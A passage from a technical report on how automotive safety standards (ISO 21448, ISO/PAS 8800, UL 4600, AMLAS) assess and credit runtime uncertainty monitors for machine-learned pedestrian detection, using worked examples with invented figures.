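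The developer then verifies the modified system on known hazardous scenarios, testing both the parts and the whole vehicle. Engineers might replay recordings made at dusk to see whether the monitor raises the alarm, then put a dummy in a dark coat on a test track to see whether the car stops. For unknown scenarios, the standard recommends methods that include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Each test has a validation target, a value the developer uses to argue that the system meets the acceptance criterion. One of ISO's examples is a set number of hours of endurance driving without hazardous behaviour.

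If the result is bad, the developer makes another modification. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian braking component, describes this loop based on a draft of the standard. The developer adds any hazardous scenario found during validation to those already known.

### Where the credit arises

ISO 21448 does not use ASILs, so a monitor cannot receive assurance-level credit under it. Neither analysis of the standard's text reports anything like the coverage grades used for hardware. A monitor can receive credit for reducing a rate, but that rate is how often the whole vehicle function behaves hazardously.

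An informative annex gives a formula for working out how much hazardous behaviour is tolerable:

tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe harm))

Suppose the acceptance criterion is one serious injury in 100 million hours. The hazardous behaviour is that the car fails to slow for someone at the kerb. In one such case in ten the person steps out, in half of those nobody manages to prevent the collision, and one collision in five causes a serious injury. The product is 0.01, so the car may fail to slow once in a million hours. If it does so once in 200,000 hours without a monitor, the monitor and fallback have to prevent 80% of the failures. With a fallback that works 95% of the time, the monitor must flag about 84% of them in time. (All these figures are invented.)

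The 84% is only the developer's working figure. The acceptance criterion applies to how often the car fails to slow, so a developer who reached the same rate by retraining the network would get the same credit.

Putze and colleagues criticise the formula on grounds that bear directly on monitors. It assumes that field data can supply the three probabilities regardless of the system. But a monitor that slows the car at dusk changes how severe a collision is, and one that hands over to a driver changes who can prevent it. The formula also covers a single hazardous behaviour, whereas a monitor can add a new one, such as a needless emergency stop. They propose a sum instead:

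P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

T is a triggering condition, B is a hazardous behaviour, and E is a hazardous event, in which the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can hurt someone. The sum runs over every known combination that could cause the harm. For a criterion that covers injuries to anyone on the road, the monitor reduces the terms for missed pedestrians but adds terms for false alarms, so the developer has to show that the total falls. The inequality assumes that harm arises only from combinations that someone has identified, so it does not cover Area 3.

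Two other parts of the annex allow evidence from below the level of the whole vehicle. In one, the developer separately estimates how often a triggering condition occurs and how likely it is to lead to hazardous behaviour. If people cross in front of the car at dusk once in ten hours, and the car fails to respond to one in 100,000 of these crossings, the rate is one failure in a million hours. The first number can come from ordinary driving and the second from targeted tests of the network, monitor and fallback together. With 97.5% confidence in each number, the developer has at least 95% confidence in the result. Betschinske and colleagues warn that figures from an earlier system may not hold for a new one, and that there is no established method for adjusting them.

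The annex also allows separate targets for redundant channels if any one channel can keep the function safe on its own. A lidar-based braking system that stops for pedestrians without using the camera might qualify. An uncertainty score probably would not, because it can indicate that the network's list of detected objects is unreliable but cannot locate a pedestrian missing from that list. Betschinske and colleagues add that the channels must not share failure modes unless the developer's statistics account for the overlap.

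### Evidence from one condition may not hold in another

An uncertainty threshold that works in clear weather may not work in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested this with ensembles of four networks trained to find cars in lidar data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public driving datasets. The system rejected detections whose uncertainty was above a threshold, and the performance target limited the share of accepted detections that were wrong. According to Patel and Jung, the statistical example in ISO 21448 assumes one environment and does not state what holds in another.

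Thresholds chosen in one condition were applied unchanged in another. In one transfer from clear weather to rain, the average share of wrong detections per frame rose from 9% to 17%, against a limit of 10%. A common research score for how well uncertainty separates right from wrong detections was 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the increase.

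At a stricter limit of 1%, some thresholds still met the target after a transfer, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Each correct detection that the monitor rejects is a real car missing from the planning software's input, so a monitor meant to remove false objects can cause real ones to be missed. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

These results treat every frame as independent evidence, although frames half a second apart show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only five of 240 transfers had a conclusive result. All five met the looser 10% limit, and none showed a failure. Choosing a threshold for the 1% limit takes at least 299 independent recordings without an error, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150. The nuScenes detector found only about 40% of the marked cars, so the percentages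 may not apply to a production system. The study shows that a test in clear weather gives little support for a claim about rain, but it doesn't establish that thresholds usually fail in rain.

Patel and Jung advise developers to treat a condition with too little data as unverified and to record more data for it. If the threshold fails in that condition, the developer can choose a different threshold for it, restrict where the car drives, or add a safeguard later in the processing chain.

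### When the monitor brakes for nothing

Automatic emergency braking resembles a monitor with a fallback, since it checks whether the driver is about to hit something and brakes if so. A false alarm may cause the car behind to run into the braking car. ISO/PAS 21448, the 2019 predecessor that ISO has since withdrawn, had an annex on how to define and validate an acceptable false alarm rate for such systems. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the annex's example used field data to estimate the probability of a rear-end collision without emergency braking.

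The 2022 edition has a similar example, reconstructed by Betschinske and colleagues, in which unintended braking must be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. Suppose drivers in a country cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 3 million kilometres. The developer can then tolerate one unintended braking event every 3 million kilometres, or fewer with a safety factor. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the limit of one event takes about 9 million kilometres of test driving without any unintended braking.

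The benchmark is strict in that most needless braking does not cause a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is also lenient, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision and so doesn't justify the whole allowance.

An uncertainty monitor that can brake also needs a target of this kind. The hypothetical monitor from the earlier example made a needless emergency stop every 100 hours. At 50 km/h, that is one every 5,000 kilometres, or 600 times the benchmark rate. If the developer counts only collisions, and one stop in 200 causes one, the rate is one per million kilometres, still three times the benchmark. A gentler response, such as slowing down, could cause fewer collisions, but the developer would have to show that as well.

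### After release

The 2022 edition added a clause on the operation phase. It requires a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, which includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. This process is separate from the runtime monitor and is used to find patterns over months, whereas the runtime monitor has about a second to react to one pedestrian.

If the monitor's detection rate drops in winter, as in the earlier example, the field process should reveal the drop and lead to a fix, such as a lower speed limit at dusk.

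Alarm logs can reveal false alarms, but they have no entry for a pedestrian whom both the network and the monitor missed. The carmaker has to look for those cases in other sources, such as collision reports, records of sudden braking by drivers, or recordings that people label afterwards.

*CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how learned components perform in different situations, notes that runtime monitors typically report whether the system has violated a constraint but don't quantify the probability of failure. The car may also be unable to determine whether it is in rain or at night, so engineers may not know which situation's estimate to update with a new observation.

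### Can anyone test a monitor for the unknown?

A monitor would be most valuable in Area 3, where engineers have not foreseen the danger. But they cannot test it on Area 3 scenarios, because any scenario they find and test moves to Area 2. The National Academies describe the same paradox for novelty detectors.

In *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, Henne, Gansloser and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that calibrated confidence, combined with detection of unfamiliar inputs, can reduce the space of unknown unsafe scenarios. The argument has some merit. If the car slows down for a strange object, the scenario is still unknown but may no longer be hazardous, which would move it from Area 3 to Area 4. If engineers later study the recording, the scenario becomes known too.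 But both changes depend on the monitor detecting the object, and Henne and colleagues report that a calibrated network loses its calibration on inputs too different from its training data.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) argues that because testing every scenario is impossible, two monitors, one for the function and one for anomalies, should handle the scenarios that testing misses. That is a good reason to fit a monitor, and an assessor might give it evidence credit. It can't support rate credit, because the monitor's detection rate in those untested scenarios hasn't been measured.

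Long-term driving on real roads, which ISO 21448 itself proposes, is better evidence. A test fleet on representative routes encounters unknown scenarios about as often as customers will, and nobody has to list those scenarios first. The results include the effects of what the monitor catches, misses and wrongly flags. Engineers can't tell from the results alone how much the monitor contributed, but they could estimate this by replaying the recordings with the monitor switched off.

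Field tests are difficult because they require so much driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the driving and found that none could fully replace field tests. They also note that targets derived in the same way for higher levels of automation would be infeasible. If a hazardous event occurs during the test, the developer may have to modify the system and start again. A claim that a monitor reduces a driverless car's risk from unknown scenarios will therefore probably rest on both limited driving data and argument.

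### Machine learning and the next edition

The 2019 document had an informative annex on the implications of off-line training, which takes place before the system is in use. The annexes of the 2022 edition are also informative, so any guidance there on machine learning cannot require a developer to fit an uncertainty monitor or reach a particular detection rate. The bibliography lists two papers on uncertainty in computer vision, including Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, so ISO's experts were aware of such methods.

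The revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025 and reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO. The *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body, lists ISO's functional safety group as responsible for the work. ISO's abstract for the new edition opens with the same scope as the 2022 text and gives no sign of a change in how the standard credits monitors.

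## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of monitors for learned components in road vehicles?

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO's scope statement lists three sources of dangerous behaviour in the AI elements of production road vehicles: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. For the missed pedestrian, too few dark coats in the training data would lead to an output insufficiency. A bug in the code that runs the network would be a systematic error, and a flipped bit in its memory would be a random hardware error.

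ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise performance, which doesn't depend on awareness of the traffic situation. The vehicle-level team still does the hazard analysis, so the figure for how often the car may miss a pedestrian comes from the ISO 21448 process, not from ISO/PAS 8800.

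ISO sells the 172-page text but publishes the introduction, scope and contents list for free. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the requirements for four stages of development and applies them to a network that finds stop signs. Hawkins lectures at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO one. Putze and colleagues found the word "shall" only in the objectives of ISO 21448, but many of the detailed requirements that Hawkins restates contain it. An assessor therefore has more to check against than with ISO 21448, even though a Publicly Available Specification ranks below a full standard.

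The requirements are still general. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk. Each developer has to write an assurance argument for the particular project, which is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that the AI system meets its safety requirements. This suits evidence credit, which needs no fixed figure.

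### Which monitors fall under the specification

According to ISO, the guidance applies to any AI that may foreseeably receive safety requirements, whether the AI performs the function itself or serves as a safety mechanism. If a developer gives a safety task to an autoencoder that checks camera images for unfamiliar content, the guidance applies and the autoencoder needs its own requirements, data and tests, just as a pedestrian detector does. A light sensor with a fixed threshold contains no AI, so ISO 26262 is enough for its malfunctions.

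A monitor that applies a threshold to softmax confidence uses ordinary code to check a score from the trained network. A developer would probably have to treat the score as an AI output with its own safety requirements, because testing the code would not show whether the score is right.

Hawkins puts a conventional input monitor inside the AI system. A pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and the rejection can trigger a safe state elsewhere in the vehicle. The network's developer can then assume a minimum image quality, which modestly reduces the kinds of image for which they must show that the network works. The drawback is that the car loses any usable image the filter rejects.

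The requirements that Hawkins restates do not oblige developers to fit a runtime monitor. Developers must define sufficient measures against AI errors, but these can be architectural measures (such as a monitor), development measures (such as better training), or both. The same choice applies to a learned monitor, so developers don't have to add a second monitor to check it.

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that developers must not exempt a component because it is rated QM under ISO 26262, the label for risks too low for an ASIL. In their driver-assistance example, the ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 analyses both rated the harm as severe but probably survivable and the situation as normally controllable. The ISO 26262 rating also depends on how often the situation arises, and the low frequency reduced it to QM. ISO 21448 makes no allowance for rarity, so it requires a residual risk assessment for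 the same hazard. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that every AI perception component needs the ISO 21448 analysis, and that any component with a hazard then also needs ISO/PAS 8800.

The component in Abbaspour and colleagues' example checks whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving, which makes it a kind of ODD monitor. A developer who skipped the analysis because of the QM rating would be relying on a monitor that no one had examined. Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that the residual risk was too high, so the example doesn't show how often QM components pose serious hazards. But the rating rules alone are enough to show that a QM rating can't rule out a serious hazard.

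### What the developer produces at each stage

Hawkins lists the "work products" (documents and other results) that each of the four stages must produce. The last column applies them to a hypothetical learned monitor for the car in town.

| Stage | Work products | Example for a learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Definition of the input space; AI safety requirements; known insufficiencies and the inputs they affect | "Flag a missed pedestrian within 0.3 seconds"; known weakness with people partly behind vans |
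| Design | Architecture; development process; implemented component | An ensemble, its alarm threshold and its link to the brakes |
| Data | Dataset life cycle; dataset requirements; safety analysis of the dataset; evidence from each phase | Dusk recordings in which someone has independently marked every person |
| Verification and validation | Verification report; integrated AI system; validation report | Detection and false alarm rates, then track tests with the brakes connected |

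The developer must trace each refined requirement to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of insufficiency. The developer must also report to the vehicle-level team any inputs on which the network performs inadequately. If these include images taken at dusk, for example, and the team decides to fit a monitor, the report is a natural source of requirements for the monitor.

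The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a subclause on deriving requirements "to manage uncertainty" and another on metrics and the design of thresholds. Abbaspour and colleagues show what such requirements could look like for their road-type check. The component must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which means alerting the driver and slowing down. At the minimum rate, up to 200 milliseconds can pass before the next score, so the request may come up to 300 milliseconds after the car leaves the permitted road, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 10 metres.

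The listed requirements specify timing precisely, but none limits the score's calibration error or sets the share of wrong road classifications that the score must reveal. An overconfident component could report a score of 0.95 for a wrong classification and still comply with the alarm rule.

Another of their requirements is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the component makes 180,000 in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 false ones. The two limits are consistent only if they count different things, such as single classifications and separate episodes. A requirement on a monitor also has to specify what it counts.

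Hawkins's stop-sign network also raises this issue, because it must detect the sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, the car captures about 58 frames of each sign, so on average the network may miss the sign in about three of them, which is harmless. But the network could also detect 19 signs in every frame and miss the twentieth completely, and the overall rate would still be 95%. A monitor's detection rate has the same weakness if the developer counts frames instead of missed pedestrians.

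**Design.** According to Hawkins, developers must argue that their chosen combination of measures is effective. This requirement is the most relevant to crediting monitors, because a developer who lists a monitor among the measures has to explain why it works. The requirement, as Hawkins restates it, doesn't prescribe a form of proof.

An informative annex gives examples of measures. In the August 2024 draft, ISO listed "confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification" among training measures and put monitoring of the environment under a separate heading. This division makes sense because calibrating a network during development improves its confidence estimates, but those estimates protect people only if something in the car acts on them.

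Developers must also assess how the car's computer differs from the one used in development. For example, an engineer might shrink the networks in an ensemble so that they run fast enough in the car. The smaller networks may find nearly as many pedestrians but disagree with one another less often when they are wrong, which would weaken the uncertainty estimate. Results from the original ensemble would then be poor evidence of how well the estimate works in the car.

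The developer must look for gaps in each dataset that could lead to a breach of the safety requirements, and specify countermeasures. In Hawkins's example, the team starts with about 52,000 images from German roads, removes signs that British roads don't have, and adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the originals have too few.

The example also shows how few images may be available for each combination of features. Hawkins lists six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four grades each. That makes 1,728 combinations before the team excludes impossible ones. If the images were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30. A monitor's detection rate is measured only on the images that the network gets wrong. If the network fails on 5% of the images, each combination would have one or two failures, which is too few to measure the detection rate.

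For verification, developers must test components separately where possible and then test the integrated system, with pass/fail criteria for each test. Validation confirms that the system meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. Testing the integrated system may reveal that a monitor's alarm is correct but reaches the brakes too late.

In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data and include difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected network meets its accuracy target up to a haze level of 0.5 on a scale of artificial disturbance. One response Hawkins mentions is to renegotiate the requirements so that the car operates only up to a certain fog density. The car would then need a component to measure the fog, and if that component is learned, it would have to go through the same process from the start.

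None of the published material on ISO/PAS 8800 gives a minimum detection rate for a monitor or a limit on calibration error. Hawkins chose the figure of 95% of frames and a target of 0.90 for average precision for the stop-sign example. Abbaspour and colleagues chose their 0.80 threshold and present their list as a proof of concept. The rest of the ISO/PAS 8800 text probably doesn't set a universal figure either, given ISO's reason for avoiding detailed requirements.

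Abbaspour and colleagues describe how a monitor could be credited with lowering the rate of undesired events. The developer sets a measurable target for each AI requirement, estimates the remaining risk from tests across the operational design domain, and compares that risk with the ISO 21448 criterion, for instance one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, the developer might raise the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 and test again. The extra false alarms would also count towards the total risk.

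### Safety analysis and changes after release

In the safety analysis, engineers look for faults and AI errors that could breach the requirements, trace their causes and identify measures against them. Abbaspour and colleagues name several established methods, including fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a harmful event and work back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the car in town, one branch would be "the network misses the pedestrian and the monitor raises no alarm". A learned monitor adds its own causes to the tree, such as a training set with few examples of the network's errors.

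A fault tree can also show that an alarm is useless. If the fallback depends on the same camera as the network, a dirty lens may disable both, and even a perfect monitor would then raise an alarm with no working fallback to switch to.

ISO's contents list for ISO/PAS 8800 includes a clause on operation, with subclauses on technical safety measures, field data, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the carmaker needs a process for responding to unacceptable risks and must reapprove a modified AI system before releasing it.

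Retraining a network can make its monitor less effective, even if the monitor is unchanged. As an invented example, suppose a carmaker adds 10,000 dusk images to the training data, and the number of pedestrians the network misses falls from 100 to 50. The remaining misses may be the unusual cases that the monitor was already worst at flagging, so its detection rate could drop from 90% to 70%. The car would then miss fewer pedestrians overall, but the number missed without an alarm would rise from 10 to 15. If only the network were re-approved, this increase would go unnoticed.

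### Doubt about an output and doubt about the evidence

People often use "uncertainty" to mean both doubt about a single output and doubt about the safety argument. A confidence of 0.6 that the car's network assigns to an object is an example of the first, and an engineer's doubt that the monitor really flags 90% of missed pedestrians is an example of the second. Developers may be tempted to offer a good estimate of the first as an answer to the second.

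*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, by Burton and Herd, distinguishes prediction uncertainty from assurance uncertainty. Burton also led the ISO/PAS 8800 project, according to a University of York profile. The two kinds of uncertainty can vary separately. In fog, a network may give very low confidence scores while the engineers have excellent evidence that those scores are accurate. On a clear day in a country where nobody has tested the car, the scores may be high even though there is little evidence that they are accurate there.

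Burton and Herd describe the problem as a gap between two failure rates:

estimated failure rate = failures in the test ÷ inputs in the test

actual failure rate = Σ P(i) × F(i)

Here i is an input within the assumed operating conditions, P(i) is how likely the car is to encounter it, and F(i) is 1 if the output breaches the safety requirements and 0 otherwise. The estimate treats all test inputs as equally likely, and nobody knows P(i) exactly for a city street.

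In an earlier example, a network missed one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk, and 30% of pedestrians in winter appeared at dusk, so its actual winter miss rate is 0.37%. A test with only daytime images gives 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of 3.7, while a test divided equally between day and dusk gives 0.55%, which is too high. The network's confidence scores would be identical in all these calculations, so they can't be used to detect the error, which comes from the choice of test images.

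Burton and Herd grade this kind of doubt using a four-level hierarchy from the economist Sheila Dow. The last column applies the hierarchy to a claim that a monitor flags 90% of missed pedestrians.

| Level | What is in doubt | Question about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance events in the world | Will it flag the next missed pedestrian? |
| 2 | The precision of the measurement | Is the true rate 90%, or nearer 85%? |
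| 3 | The completeness and relevance of the evidence | Do the recordings contain the kinds of misses that will occur in service? |
| 4 | Knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work | Does anyone know which features of people and streets cause misses? |

If the monitor flagged 180 of 200 missed pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for the share it flags runs from about 85% to 93%. With 720 of 800, the interval narrows to about 88% to 92%. If the extra recordings come from the same streets in the same month, they reduce the doubt at level 2 but hardly affect levels 3 and 4, so the narrower interval can look more convincing than it should.

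Developers can address these doubts in the assurance argument through "assurance claim points", which are marked places where they add a separate argument for trusting an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 had examples of all three in an informative annex. Burton and Herd apply the idea to an out-of-distribution detector that supports a pedestrian recognition network.

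The assumption is that unfamiliar inputs will occur on the road and cause failures. To support it, the developer has to define which inputs are familiar, but nobody has a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Burton and Herd suggest, as one remedy, simplifying the task so that the car has to detect every obstacle, human or not.

The evidence consists of experiments in which the detector finds unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs are rare and hard to define, so the detector's success in the laboratory may be a poor guide to its performance on the road. Burton and Herd recommend dedicated tests that include synthetic and altered images, though they note elsewhere that such images may not match the real environment.

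The detector is meant to make the car fail less often by catching unfamiliar inputs, but the network may fail mostly on ordinary images. Burton and Herd want targeted experiments on how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they lead to errors.

Some of this is easier when developers judge a monitor by whether it flags wrong outputs, because they don't have to define "unfamiliar" and can link detection to fewer failures more directly. It is just as hard to tell whether the test recordings represent future driving.

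Burton and Herd also set out what evidence should support an architectural measure, including which types of the network's remaining errors it can mitigate and what proportion of them. For a monitor, this proportion is the main figure a developer needs for rate credit. Their paper predates ISO/PAS 8800, and no public source establishes that the specification adopted this as a requirement.

They also allow a developer who adds redundant perception or planning to relax the performance requirements on the learned model. As with the redundant channels in ISO 21448, the case for counting a lidar as redundancy would be stronger than the case for counting an uncertainty score.

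Burton and Herd propose addressing the remaining doubt by restricting where the system operates and relaxing the limits as evidence accumulates. For example, a town shuttle could start on one fixed route in daylight. Such restrictions limit the harm from errors that neither the network nor the monitor catches, and they give engineers fewer conditions to understand.

### Automated driving and the planned ISO 8800 series

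ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), also called ISO/TS 5083, covers level 3 vehicles, in which a user must be ready to take over, and level 4 vehicles, in which everyone can be a passenger. The main text covers the safety case for the whole driving system, and an informative annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these vehicles.

The definitions in ISO/TS 5083 do not fit uncertainty monitors well. A fallback follows either a failure that affects driving or an exit from the ODD, and ISO defines a failure as the result of a fault. A monitor may raise an alarm about a person in a dark coat at dusk when the car has no fault and is still inside its ODD. On a literal reading of ISO/TS 5083, that alarm would not trigger a fallback. In ISO 21448, detecting a functional insufficiency can also trigger one.

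This probably matters little in practice, since the definitions don't forbid the car from braking or slowing down. One of the document's example solutions is a design that adapts driving decisions to changes in the system's capabilities, and a monitor that slows the car when the car's perception gets worse would fit that example well. But a developer who describes every alarm as a trigger for the fallback may have to explain the difference to an assessor.

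In December 2025, ISO marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision. ISO/PAS 8800 is also due for revision, and ISO has registered two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, and Part 2 will set general requirements and an AI safety life cycle for any AI technology. ISO plans later parts with more detail on specific methods such as machine learning. Any rules for uncertainty estimates would fit better in those parts than in Part 2.

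A technical report with worked examples may arrive sooner. The project page for DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* lists a start date of 2 June 2026 and lists ISO's working group on safety and AI as responsible. A technical report can't impose requirements, but an example that includes a monitor would give developers and assessors a shared idea of what a sufficient effectiveness argument looks like.

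## What must a safety case under UL 4600 show before it relies on a monitor?

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging a finished safety case. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so the car in town would have to be a driverless taxi. The developer can build the taxi with any technology but has to argue that it is acceptably safe. UL (2023), in a news story on the current edition, gives the example of object detection. The safety case must credibly argue that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects with the sensors it has, but the standard does not prescribe lidar or any other sensor. It also doesn't require a set number of road-test miles. A developer can therefore leave out an uncertainty monitor, but a developer who relies on one has to explain why it works.

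The third and current edition added coverage of driverless trucks, requirements for what a vehicle does after an incident, and a more precise definition of the in-service measurements described below. Unlike the ISO texts, all 291 pages are free to read online after registration.

The core chapters consist of numbered clauses with "prompt elements", which are points for the safety case to address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each prompt as mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or a pitfall. Developers can leave out points that don't apply to their vehicle if they give reasons. They also have to add missing points, because UL's scope statement (2023) describes the lists as non-exhaustive. For example, a developer who knows that dark coats at dusk are a problem has to address it even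 if no prompt mentions it.

### What the case has to cover

UL's scope statement includes misleading sensor data, biased or incomplete training data, and inaccurate simulation models, all of which matter for a monitor. For example, a lack of dusk images in the training data is a reason to add a monitor. If engineers test that monitor on simulated dusk scenes, the safety case also has to address how realistic those scenes are.

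The standard does not require full service in every situation, so a taxi may slow down or stop when its perception gets worse. But a developer who excludes a condition from the operational design domain (ODD) must still address the risk of encountering it. In UL's example, a developer excludes snow, which can still fall unexpectedly during a trip. The developer therefore argues that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and gives evidence that snow is rare enough in the area for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

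Dusk is harder to exclude than snow because it comes every day. A developer who excluded it would have to schedule the taxis to be off the road before sunset. A light sensor could then handle exceptions such as a delayed trip or a dark thunderstorm, which the developer could argue are rare.

The credit a monitor can receive also depends on the fallback it triggers. UL 4600 doesn't cover credit for a human who drives or supervises the vehicle. In UL's example of a vehicle that hands over to a driver with ten seconds' warning, the standard covers whether the vehicle gives the full ten seconds, but not whether ten seconds is enough. A developer whose monitor alerts a driver would have to justify the driver's part of the response under another standard.

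False alarms count too, because safety depends on the risk of the whole item, meaning the vehicle plus anything else its safety relies on. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

### Checking the claim in service

A developer can make a thorough list of known gaps and still overlook one. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements that show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, who led the standard's drafting, and Aaron Kane define an SPI as a measured value paired with a threshold and tied to a particular claim. "Camera 1 misses 1% of objects" is not an SPI, because it has no threshold for how many misses the vehicle can tolerate given its other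 sensors.

A monitor's detection rate could have this SPI (the figures are invented):

- **Claim:** the monitor flags at least 85% of missed pedestrians in time for the taxi to respond.
- **Measurement:** the share flagged in time over the past three months. Reviewers mark every pedestrian in randomly chosen fleet recordings, and engineers compare the marks with the logs of the network and the monitor.
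- **Threshold:** 85%.

Suppose the reviewers find 200 missed pedestrians and the monitor flagged 150 of them in time. That rate of 75% violates the SPI, so the developer has to find the cause. The review takes a lot of work. At the network's 0.37% miss rate in the earlier winter example, reviewers would have to mark about 54,000 pedestrians to find 200 misses.

The sampling has to be random. If the taxis upload only recordings in which the monitor raised an alarm, the sample will contain only misses that the monitor flagged, and the measured rate will be close to 100% no matter how bad the monitor is.

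An SPI is different from a runtime monitor, although both compare a number with a threshold. Koopman and Kane point out that a single vehicle often cannot act on an SPI violation, and that some violations can be detected only in data from a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, and engineers need the fleet's history to tell whether the rate is too high.

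Ratiu and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading indicators, which give a warning before serious harm occurs. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The detection rate and the number of unexpected fallback activations are both leading indicators. The number of activations is much easier to measure than the detection rate but harder to interpret, since a drop could mean that the network has improved or that the monitor has got worse.

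The provision closest to rate credit is in the clause on risk mitigation. It highly recommends using leading measurements to estimate the risk that remains after mitigation, then comparing the estimate with what happens and correcting the measurements. Suppose a developer estimates that, with the monitor, a taxi fails to slow for a pedestrian at the kerb once in a million hours, and that one such failure in 20 leads to a collision. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, should then have about two of these collisions a year. If it has seven, the estimate is probably wrong, and the monitor's detection rate is one of the figures to re-examine.

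Although a violated SPI shows that a claim is false, the claim can also be false while the SPI is satisfied. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs" to check whether the indicators themselves are adequate. One tracks losses that occur while every lower-level SPI is within its threshold. If collisions with pedestrians increased while the monitor's measured detection rate stayed at 88%, the developer would know that the set of indicators was incomplete.

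UL 4600 also requires developers to record which version of a component each SPI measurement came from, and to consider updating the SPIs when they update the software. This matters for a monitor because, as in the earlier example, retraining the network can lower the monitor's detection rate.

### What AMLAS adds

UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. For the learned component, a developer can use AMLAS, a method from the University of York set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It has six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, and each provides a reusable pattern for part of the safety argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

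AMLAS is voluntary guidance, but it is more specific than UL 4600 about monitors. At the deployment stage, the system "shall" monitor the model's outputs and internal states to identify erroneous behaviour. Developers must also monitor the key assumptions behind the model and have a way to reduce the risk if one fails. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, engineers assume that a car will use its pedestrian detector only in daylight. The car measures the light and hands control to a human driver when it gets too dark. A driverless taxi would need a different response, such as pulling over.

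Developers keep an "erroneous behaviour log" of the errors they expect, based on test results. They must then argue that the system monitors these errors well enough to identify any that could breach a safety requirement, and that it responds acceptably. A monitor with no working fallback would not satisfy this part of the argument.

The system can also respond without raising an alarm. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who briefly disappears behind another object. People don't vanish, so the system can ignore a gap of a few frames in detecting someone it has already found. In another example, a detector must be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every frame, so the system takes the majority result over several. If a detector were right on 80% of single frames and its errors were independent between frames, a majority of five frames would be right 94% of the time.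 But a network that misses a dark coat in one frame will often miss it in the next, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

The log also limits what the argument covers. Developers have to justify that they have identified enough of the possible errors, but they can't design a specific response to an error they didn't predict. AMLAS requires an argument that the component stays safe in operation but leaves the details to other guidance. UL 4600's SPIs can provide some of the evidence for this argument.

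AMLAS also offers something close to assurance-level credit. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce the "assurance burden" on the learned component, whose safety requirements should reflect this. A conventional lidar-based braking system could therefore justify less demanding requirements for the camera network. The note doesn't extend this to redundancy from a learned monitor.

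### A short argument for the missed pedestrian

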